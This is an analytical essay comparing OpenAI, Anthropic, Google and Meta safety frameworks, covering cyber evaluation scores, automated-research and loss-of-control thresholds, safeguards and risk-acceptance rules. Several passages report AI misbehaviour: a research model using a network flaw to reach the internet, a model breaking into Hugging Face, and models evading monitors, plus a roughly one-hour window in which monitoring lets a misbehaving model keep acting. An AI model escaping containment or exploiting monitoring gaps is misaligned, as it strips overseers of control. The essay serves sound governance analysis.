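To compare Anthropic's unwritten limit with OpenAI's written ones, an analyst needs a test that both companies' models have taken. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs one. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute uses 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. It also tests whether models can complete long attacks on simulated networks. One simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps.

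| Model | Expert-level tasks passed | Full completions of The Last Ones | Company's cyber rating | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | High | General |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | None | Selected organizations |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 52.4% | None reported | High | General |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 48.6% | None reported | None | General |

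*GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* is the source of the figure for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look about equally capable. They are less than three percentage points apart on the expert tasks, and the difference between completing the simulation two and three times in ten attempts means very little. With two completions, a model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and with three, from about 7% to 65%.

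OpenAI, which has a cyber threshold, rated GPT-5.5 High and released it to the public with safeguards. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it withheld a similar model from the public. This is the clearest evidence that a missing threshold doesn't imply a high risk tolerance.

The scores also show roughly where Anthropic's unwritten limit was. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 generally but not Mythos Preview, so its limit for general access in April was above 48.6% on the expert tasks and no higher than 68.6%. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so its limit must have been above 71.4%. The two ranges don't overlap, so on this measure Anthropic began restricting whole models at a lower level of ability than OpenAI did.

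That doesn't establish that Anthropic accepts less risk, because a company can release a model publicly and still restrict access to its dangerous abilities. OpenAI screened cyber requests to its public models and gave some users more freedom only after vetting them. Suppose GPT-5.5 would cause 100 damaging attacks a year without safeguards, and screening stops 95 of them. Mythos Preview might also cause 100 if anyone could use it, but only five, through theft or a dishonest employee, if access were limited to selected organizations. The two companies would then accept the same residual risk. Anthropic may also have limited access because it trusted its own screening less than OpenAI trusted its screening, which wouldn't imply a lower risk tolerance.

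The ranges also don't depend on ability alone. The institute's expert tasks measure general hacking skill, whereas Anthropic was mainly concerned about models finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software. If Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at that skill, an average over 95 tasks could hide the difference. The simulated networks also lack the staff who might notice an intruder and respond in a real organization.

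GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 scored less than four points apart, and both companies made their models generally available, but only OpenAI attached a formal rating. The declarations differ because of the companies' paperwork. An analyst who counted one declared crossing for GPT-5.4 and none for Opus 4.7 could easily mistake this for a difference in how dangerous the companies thought their models were.

Newer results narrow down OpenAI's Critical level slightly. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, though its setup may have differed from the institute's. Even under identical conditions, two equally good models would produce a gap as large as that between seven and two about 7% of the time by chance. But if the improvement is real, a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network more often than not and OpenAI may still rate it High rather than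 Critical.

This doesn't conflict with the Critical threshold, because the simulated network may be less well defended than the hardened systems OpenAI has in mind. The institute also has a harder simulation of an industrial control system, called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed when the institute tested GPT-5.5. Scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview on the same tests of that difficulty would give more evidence about whether Anthropic's unwritten limit lies near OpenAI's High level or its Critical one.

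## Comparing the thresholds for automated AI research and loss of control

People who write about AI safety use the word "autonomy" for two hazards. The first is that AI could do so much AI research that new abilities arrive faster than people can test them. The second is that an AI system could act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they can't correct. Either could happen without the other. For example, a model could speed up research while staying under control if it designed better training methods and handed every result to its developers. And a model that is mediocre at research could still sabotage a company that gave it access to all its systems.

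OpenAI used to treat automated AI research and loss of control as one category, Model Autonomy. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI split that category into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources). It set High and Critical levels for self-improvement, partly because self-improvement needs different tests. The other two became research categories, which have no levels.

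Anthropic once had a threshold for autonomous replication too. In an October 2024 revision, it added a threshold for AI research and turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts further testing. It made the second change because it no longer thought the abilities it had described required ASL-3 protections. Its view of the danger had changed, so this is not evidence that it had begun to accept more risk.

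The current thresholds for AI research are as follows.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of improvement in one fifth of the time, sustainably for several months | Progress in 2024 |
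| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | Its human researchers, or progress without significant AI help |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model makes AI progress accelerate substantially | Historical rates |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The human team |
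| Meta, loss of control 1 | New abilities and behaviors emerge faster than the organization can evaluate them | Its own evaluation processes |

### Replacing the researchers

Anthropic's and Google's thresholds for replacing researchers could be reached a year or more apart because they treat cost differently. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and an AI system that can do the same job costs $5 million. Anthropic would count that researcher as replaceable, but Google would not. If the price of running the system halves every six months, it would take about 14 months to fall to $1 million and meet Google's threshold.

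The comparison also depends heavily on what Google means by "any team". It probably means that the model could do the work of every team. If it means at least one team, a model could reach Google's level by automating a small group that cleans data, long before a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

OpenAI's threshold of a superhuman research scientist has no cost limit. Read literally, it would include an agent that outperformed the company's best scientists even if the agent cost $1 billion a year to run. But "superhuman" also requires more ability than Anthropic's or Google's description, which a model could meet by only matching the people it replaced.

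### Converting the speeds

Anthropic and OpenAI also define thresholds by the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of that speed. OpenAI's is met when a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI says this might be "just 4 weeks", which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks.

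Anthropic gives an example of what it means by double the rate. If developers normally triple both their computing and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined effect grows ninefold a year. At double the rate, two years of growth happen in one, so the effect grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In general, if the effect normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, it grows by *g^k* at *k* times the normal rate. At five times the rate, it would grow by 9^5, or about 59,000-fold.

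That is 729 times as large as 81, but the ratio depends on the period the analyst chooses, so it doesn't mean OpenAI's threshold is 729 times as permissive. Over six months, growth is threefold at normal speed, ninefold at double speed and 243-fold at five times the speed, so the ratio is 27. Comparing the speeds is better because they differ by a factor of 2.5 over any period.

AI might have to accelerate research by more than these speeds suggest. In Anthropic's example, half of the progress comes from extra computing power, and better ideas don't speed up data center construction. If computing power only triples as usual, an 81-fold gain in a year requires methods to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' normal improvement. To reach OpenAI's speed, methods would have to make nine years' normal improvement in one.

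Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers, which is why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. If the speed of research on methods rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, tripling that speed would take nine times as many researchers, or AI systems that could do as much work. Increasing it ninefold would take 81 times as many. The two thresholds would then be nine times apart in the labor they require, compared with 2.5 times apart in speed.

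By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's High level is well below Anthropic's doubling. If every researcher gets an assistant as productive as they are, the effective workforce doubles. Even without diminishing returns, methods then improve twice as fast, and overall progress is one and a half times as fast.

| Threshold | Overall speed | Growth in a year | Time for a normal year's progress | Speed of research on methods |
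|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 1 | 9× | 12 months | 1 |
| OpenAI, High (a generous estimate) | 1.5 | 27× | 8 months | 2 |
| Anthropic, doubling | 2 | 81× | 6 months | 3 |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5 | 59,049× | 2.4 months | 9 |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the biological and cyber thresholds but not the High threshold for self-improvement, on the grounds that models below it aren't frightening in this respect. But the gap between High and Critical is wide. If the speed of progress doubled every year, it would take 16 months to go from two to five times the 2024 speed. In those 16 months, AI would advance as far as it would in more than four years at the 2024 speed.

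### How the baselines change the gap

The conversions so far assume that both companies start from the same normal rate of progress, but their baselines differ. OpenAI's is fixed at the 2024 rate. To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress has to be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

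In the table below, the rate of progress in 2024 is 1, and Anthropic's baseline is whichever of its two comparisons is higher.

| Assumption | Anthropic's baseline | Speed that meets Anthropic's test | Speed that meets OpenAI's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress without AI runs at the 2024 rate | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| AI already supplied a fifth of the progress in 2024 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5 | 3.1 |
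| Progress without AI has risen by half since 2024 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Progress without AI has reached two and a half times the 2024 rate | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Anthropic's baseline can rise without any contribution from AI if companies buy more computers or hire more people. OpenAI's threshold would stay the same, so the gap between the two thresholds would narrow. If the baseline rose enough, Anthropic's threshold would be the harder one to reach. The companies may also have progressed at different rates in 2024, in which case even "five times 2024" would be a different rate of progress at each company.

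Anthropic's test can also leave out a large effect of AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to 0.6 times its 2024 rate, but AI keeps it at 1.2 times that rate. In July 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold to make clear that this doubling doesn't count, reasoning that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the existing trend might continue. The threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. Anthropic concedes that it has found this hard to turn into a workable test.

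### Acting before the proof arrives

Anthropic's threshold applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling, and automation only has to be a plausible cause. OpenAI's speed indicator requires that a model caused the acceleration and that the acceleration lasts for several months.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this allows about three years of progress to accumulate before the indicator applies. That is true if "several" means about seven months, since seven months at five times the old speed produces 35 months of progress. If it means three months, only 15 months of progress accumulate. OpenAI might also have a superhuman research agent before then, which would be enough to meet the Critical threshold.

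The essay's other objections are harder to answer. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement precisely or specify the number of months, and it decides for itself whether its models have reached the level. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety report that had no outside evaluators.

The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's *time horizon* reaches two months, as evaluated by an independent body. The nonprofit METR defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This limit would be much clearer than OpenAI's, but checking it would be slow because someone has to time people on two-month tasks. It also measures a model's ability instead of how much the model speeds up research. A model could complete two-month projects and still barely accelerate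 research if computing power were the bottleneck.

### Thresholds without a stated speed

Google gives no figure for "substantially accelerating", so its acceleration level could be higher or lower than Anthropic's doubling. The model must also have already *been used* to accelerate development, so even a model with enormous research ability couldn't reach the level until Google's staff had used it and development had sped up as a result.

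This may be less careless than it sounds. When Google tests for weapons capabilities, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can treat its own rate of progress as evidence.

Meta uses almost the same phrase as Google but suggests a way to apply it. Meta would consider progress substantially faster if, in each of several fields, models saturated at least two of the latest benchmarks within six months of their release. A benchmark is saturated when models score so highly that it stops being informative.

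The result of Meta's test would depend heavily on how difficult the benchmarks are. If the best models already score 70% when a benchmark comes out, they might saturate it in four months at the ordinary pace of progress. If they start at 2%, saturation might take two years at the ordinary pace and one year at double the pace, so the test would miss a doubling. Meta also looks at whether a model can do a senior engineer's research tasks by itself, which may put its threshold closer to OpenAI's High than to Anthropic's doubling.

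Meta's threshold depends on whether its evaluators can keep up with AI development. Suppose a full evaluation takes six weeks and a new generation of models arrives every 20 weeks. If development doubles in speed, the evaluators have ten weeks, which is still enough, but at five times the speed they have only four. If Meta cut the evaluation to three weeks, it could stay below its threshold even at OpenAI's Critical speed. Faster evaluation therefore raises the speed of development that Meta can accept, but it doesn't change the speeds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds.

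### Loss of control

The loss-of-control thresholds describe conditions under which people might no longer know what a model is doing or be able to stop it. They have no common measure, such as speed, by which to compare them.

| Company | Threshold or category | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Loss of the ability to evaluate an AI's safety before deployment, or to monitor it in operation | Ability, with tests of the model's inclinations |
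| Google | Stealth and situational awareness (a Tracked Capability Level) | Ability |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Ability, how heavily people rely on the system, and what it can access |
| OpenAI | Research categories such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards | No capability level |

A model reaches Google's level if it is good enough at understanding its own situation and getting past basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Anthropic's threshold also depends on how heavily people rely on the system, so a model that a few scientists used on an isolated computer might reach Google's level but not Anthropic's. Anthropic expects its threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use internally.

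Conversely, a system that meets Anthropic's description probably also meets Google's. If a system could plausibly sabotage its developer badly enough to make a global catastrophe more likely, Google would struggle to rule out a significant loss of human control.

Google, Anthropic and Meta all allow for uncertainty in these thresholds. Google writes "cannot rule out" and Anthropic writes "plausible", while Meta also counts some abilities that it can't exclude with reasonable confidence. A company with poor tests can rule out less, so it would reach such a threshold earlier than a company with good tests and an identical model. An early declaration might therefore reflect weak evidence rather than caution.

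OpenAI has no level for loss of control, but it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this means its effective threshold for misaligned AI is the first of the weapons, hacking or self-improvement levels that a model reaches. If the reading OpenAI defended in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute applies here too, the report would be required only if the model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's listed response to autonomous replication is to make it a tracked category, so it may set a threshold later.

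The risk from a misaligned model also depends on its tendencies. Google may accept a model that has reached its stealth level if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Meta gives two illustrative limits for models that pass its initial capability tests: at least 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI also uses, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behavior by AI agents. If Meta's first figure is the share of honest answers, Meta allows somewhat more dishonesty than xAI, which requires a dishonesty rate below half.

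An analyst has to treat a model's inclinations differently from those of human attackers, because all copies of a model share the same weights. If 1 in 1,000 users wants to do harm, a company with a million users can expect about 1,000 would-be attackers, and it can learn from the first few it catches. But if a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being inclined toward sabotage, probably either none of its copies or nearly all of them will have that inclination. The company might see no warning signs before it faced thousands of misbehaving systems.

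### What Anthropic and OpenAI have found

Anthropic has declared that it has crossed its threshold for automated research, but hasn't said that any released model did. At the start of November 2026, the company warned in documents for its stock market listing that it might soon reach the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not yet identified any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not always immediately noticed significant acceleration.

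On November 10, Anthropic declared in its next filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

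Anthropic could make this declaration because its policy includes the word "expect". OpenAI's speed indicator has no equivalent, so if OpenAI's researchers had the same forecast for their own models, they would have nothing to declare under that indicator until the acceleration had happened.

Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months earlier. The nonprofit METR had access to much of the company's unpublished data when it assessed the August report on risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed what METR calls its "early warning threshold" by then.

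METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that means nearly twice the rate without AI, it falls just short of the doubling required by one of Anthropic's two comparisons. The other requires progress to be twice as fast as in the best earlier period, and METR's finding doesn't show whether it was.

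Anthropic doesn't seem to think it has met the other half of its threshold, AI that can replace its researchers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future.

OpenAI's public position is less specific. OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under version 2 of its framework, below High for self-improvement. In September 2026 it wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects current progress to lead to recursive self-improvement.

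OpenAI's September statement suggests that it considers its models below Critical, but they could still be at High. Even if all its researchers had excellent AI assistants, OpenAI could truthfully say that its AI was not yet improving itself without people. The statement is also compatible with Anthropic's declaration, because progress could double while people still directed the research. We can't tell from these announcements whether AI is accelerating research more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

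A common measure of progress would help. In late November, OpenAI proposed basing shared limits on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI built o1 and o3 around that kind of reasoning, so perplexity might miss much of the improvement from o1 to o3, which OpenAI uses as its example of a generation. The published scores also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't check.

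### Inferring a tolerance when the harm has no limit

The ceiling model requires a figure for the harm, but the harm from loss of control could be anything up to the death of everyone alive, and some people would add the loss of all future generations. A company that accepted one expected death a year could allow only a 1-in-8-billion yearly chance of an event that killed 8 billion people, and nobody could demonstrate that a risk is that small.

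The threshold is compatible with several explanations for why a company keeps developing such models. The company might accept far more than one expected death a year, or believe that the probability is negligible. It might also think that the benefits justify the risk, or that rivals would create the same risk anyway.

The historical record puts almost no limit on how high the risk of a global catastrophe could be. Suppose four companies have each run advanced models for three years without a catastrophe, and treat these as 12 independent company-years. An annual risk of 22% per company would still have left a 5% chance of no catastrophe, so by the usual statistical standard the record rules out only risks above about 22% a year. Even this bound is too optimistic, because the safety of weaker models is poor evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

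For automated research, an analyst can at least compare the speeds of progress that the companies specify. OpenAI's Critical speed is higher than Anthropic's, unless the rate of progress without AI has risen a great deal since 2024. But to infer risk tolerance, the analyst would also need to know how dangerous each company thinks its specified speed is. If Anthropic believed that doubling the rate of progress brought a 1% chance of catastrophe, and OpenAI believed that multiplying it by five brought a 0.1% chance, OpenAI would be accepting less risk by its own estimate, even though its threshold is set at a higher speed.

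In its review, METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July, but still considered the risk of catastrophe from those models low. Anthropic's declaration in November is therefore not an admission that it accepts a high risk, though someone who knew only the threshold's name could easily read it as one.

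## Comparing what each company does once a threshold is reached

A company that acts early but adds weak safeguards may accept more harm than one that acts late and adds strong ones.

Suppose two companies score their models on the same test (all numbers here are invented). Without safeguards, a model that scores 40 would cause an expected 10 deaths a year, and this figure doubles with every ten additional points. Company A adds safeguards once a model scores 40, but they remove only half the risk. Company B adds none until a model scores 60, but its safeguards then remove 99% of the risk.

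| Score | Expected deaths a year without safeguards | Accepted by Company A | Accepted by Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 160 | 80 | 1.6 |

The most harm Company B accepts is almost 40 expected deaths a year, from a model just below its threshold. Company A accepts 40 at a score of 70, and more at higher scores. Company A is more cautious only for models that score between 40 and 60, so comparing the thresholds alone would make it look more cautious than it is.

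Meta changed both its thresholds and its responses in April 2026. Its High level used to require that a model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and now requires only that it "substantially contribute" to one. But Meta also replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at Critical, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at High. More models now reach its thresholds, but Meta can go ahead with any of them if its safeguards are good enough. We can't tell from the thresholds alone whether Meta now accepts more risk or less.

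The thresholds for automated AI research involve a similar trade-off, since on paper Anthropic acts earlier but less drastically than OpenAI. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress, which comes well before OpenAI's fivefold acceleration. Once it is met, Anthropic plans mainly to research much stronger security, log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs, test its models' alignment, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews. It commits to delaying development only under certain conditions that involve its competitors. OpenAI's rule is to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

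### Safeguards against theft and misuse

Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, so other protections depend on keeping the weights secure. Google and Anthropic both refer to RAND's security scale, which rates defenses from 1 to 5 by how capable an attacker they should stop. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the best state hackers.

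| Hazard | Google's recommended level | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | 2+ | ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | No separate threshold | ASL-3 protections for more uses | Roughly level 4 |
| Cyberattack | 2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
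| AI that speeds up AI research | 3 | Research on much stronger security | Roughly level 4 |
| AI that replaces researchers | 4 | Research on much stronger security | Roughly level 4 |

Google's security level 3 includes measures that prevent anyone from accessing the weights on their own, and level 4 adds measures to isolate the weights. Google recommends only level 2+ for biological weapons because the people a model at that threshold would help most are unlikely to be skilled thieves. For cyberattack, it also weighs the loss of innovation and concludes that higher security probably wouldn't justify it.

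Google's security levels are recommendations for the whole field, and Google may accept a lower level if it judges its own security measures adequate, for example because they match what other developers apply to similar models. It also emphasizes that the whole field has to adopt level 4. An analyst who assumed that Google would always apply level 4 to an AI that could replace its researchers might therefore underestimate the risk Google accepts.

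Anthropic has changed its ASL-3 protections without changing the threshold that triggers them, so a comparison of thresholds would have missed the change. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it first used those protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders controlled by a foreign state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued, reasonably, that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's refusals on almost any subject) was more likely than theft to cause this.

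OpenAI doesn't place its High security standard on the RAND scale. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists measures such as encrypting the weights, requiring several people to approve access, and keeping detailed logs. The list doesn't specify which attackers these measures should stop, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's standard is stricter than Google's 2+.

Anthropic sets a minimum standard for the *classifier guards* it uses against misuse, which are separate systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. These guards must be at least as robust as the first version Anthropic built. Google instead describes a process in which its staff add safeguards, try to break them, and assess the remaining risk until they judge it acceptable. Google's approach is easier to adapt to a new attack, but it gives outsiders less idea of how strong the safeguards will be.

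The companies also differ over which uses of a model need safeguards. For weapons and cyberattack risks, Google assesses its deployment mitigations only before external release, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions adequately address misuse by its own staff. For AI research and misalignment risks, it also assesses mitigations before high-risk internal uses. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any Critical model. OpenAI's framework would therefore require more than Google's of a developer that kept a very capable hacking model in-house.

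### How OpenAI applied its halt rule to Astra

OpenAI's halt rule exists because version 2 of its framework doesn't describe the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI is supposed to stop developing such a model until it has specified them. In August 2026, Astra became the first model to test this rule.

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it would slow Astra's development, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical. Axios said the framework required the slowdown.

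OpenAI let some work on Astra continue, however, if it already met new security requirements. As of August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met those requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

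This may have been consistent with the rule. If the new requirements counted as the missing Critical standard, OpenAI had specified its safeguards and could resume any work that met them. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, and on August 18 it described the requirements as ones it had "defined and started implementing". A company could end this kind of halt in a day by writing a weak standard. The rule therefore shows that OpenAI wants stronger protection at Critical, but not how much risk it would accept with that protection in place.

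The pause was only partly a response to the Critical threshold. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It gave both the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down in August. An analyst who attributed the whole delay to the threshold would overestimate how strictly OpenAI responded to it.

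The new monitoring was easier to link to the threshold. OpenAI already required it when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluations. On August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system may take up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a misbehaving model could keep acting for about an hour.

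OpenAI's response also depends on how well it judges its models' abilities, because a strict response is of no use if OpenAI doesn't realize that it applies. The Next Web reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

On September 1, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime. Later that month, it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes as significantly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned these protections might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

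OpenAI therefore doesn't refuse to release a model just because it is rated Critical, though the halt rule alone might suggest that it would. It gave the public a restricted version of Astra but limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, even though the two models had the same rating. CNA reported that OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to every approved member of its program for advanced security work.

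OpenAI's most complete halt was unrelated to any threshold. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reported that on September 20 a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An analyst who considered only the written thresholds would miss both decisions, which are among the best evidence of what OpenAI won't accept.

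### How each company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

Safeguards rarely remove all the risk, so each framework needs some test for what remains.

| Company | Test | What the company considers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | How well the safeguards work | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google | Residual risk is at an "acceptable level" | Safeguards, scale of release, other public models, past incidents | A governance body inside the company |
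| Anthropic | Benefits justify the risk | Remaining risk and benefits to the world | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Meta | Risk is no higher than that of a "moderate or lower" model | Resistance to attacks, results of refusal tests | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

OpenAI's phrase could describe very different policies. "Minimize" suggests reducing the risk as far as possible, while "sufficiently" suggests stopping at some limit that OpenAI doesn't give. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which makes the framework much less of a commitment. If OpenAI's tests show that safeguards remove 99% of the risk, it matters a great deal whether OpenAI must be 60% or 99% confident that the tests are right.

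Google's *proportionality clause* lets it weigh a safeguard's benefits against its drawbacks, even though its test looks like a ceiling on harm. Under the clause, safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Suppose a new filter would cut a model's expected harm from two deaths a year to one, but would also make the model useless to most biologists. A company with a ceiling of one death a year would have to add the filter or withhold the model. Google could decide that the filter was disproportionate and release the model without it.

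Anthropic makes its *risk-benefit determination* in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These reports must also discuss the absolute risk that remains from each hazard. Because Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, it may have no fixed limit on risk for an analyst to infer. But it also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models already pose most of that risk. Such an acknowledgment would be better evidence of its risk tolerance than anything in its thresholds.

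Meta's test is the most useful to an analyst because it is the only one that ties the accepted risk to the threshold. An analyst who could estimate the risk from a model just below Meta's High threshold would also know roughly the most risk Meta should accept from any model after safeguards.

However, the example Meta gives seems lenient. On BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses questions that could help someone make a biological weapon, Meta would require safe responses at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% when someone attacks the safeguards using typical methods. A model could therefore meet the requirement while giving unsafe answers to a fifth of the questions when people asked them plainly, and to three fifths under attack.

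Such a model seems more dangerous than one that can't help much with a weapon, though perhaps most of the information in BioTIER is harmless without further steps. Meta calls the figures illustrative, may raise them for more capable models, and also looks for consistent refusal against the best attacks it has found. If Meta relies mainly on these other requirements to limit risk, we can infer little about its tolerance from the two percentages.

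### OpenAI's acceptance rule and the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI has a more explicit acceptance rule in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. If a model's residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy it without further safeguards. If the risk is within those levels, with a safety margin, OpenAI may keep developing the model, use it internally and deploy it. It also has to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

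The upper two of the document's three risk tiers mostly repeat the High and Critical thresholds for biology and cyberattack, although Tier 2 for cyberattack specifies that the model helps "small organizations". A Tier 1 model gives little more help than public sources, or helps with familiar methods of attack.

OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework sets no level for. At Tier 2, a model is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this provisional and has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

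None of these tiers has its own list of required safeguards. OpenAI considers the tiers when it assesses residual risk, and the outcome depends on how much risk it thinks is acceptable. Its one example of a safety margin is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. This brings safeguards in earlier, as it did with Astra, but doesn't determine how far below the limit the remaining risk has to be.

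Much of this structure comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each major risk, mainly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further steps, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess it again.

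The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or number of deaths. One company could accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and both could comply if they followed the procedure and justified their criteria. Outsiders therefore have reason to expect written acceptance criteria from the companies that signed the Code, but not to expect those criteria to be similar. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out.

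### When competitors take fewer precautions

Some companies may weaken their safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with less protection. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (a London research nonprofit), examined the 13 safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six of the companies, including all four compared here, considered risk relative to their competitors' models.

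They call the reasoning intuitive. If terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company that refuses to help them prevents little harm, but it still pays for its safeguards and may lose customers.

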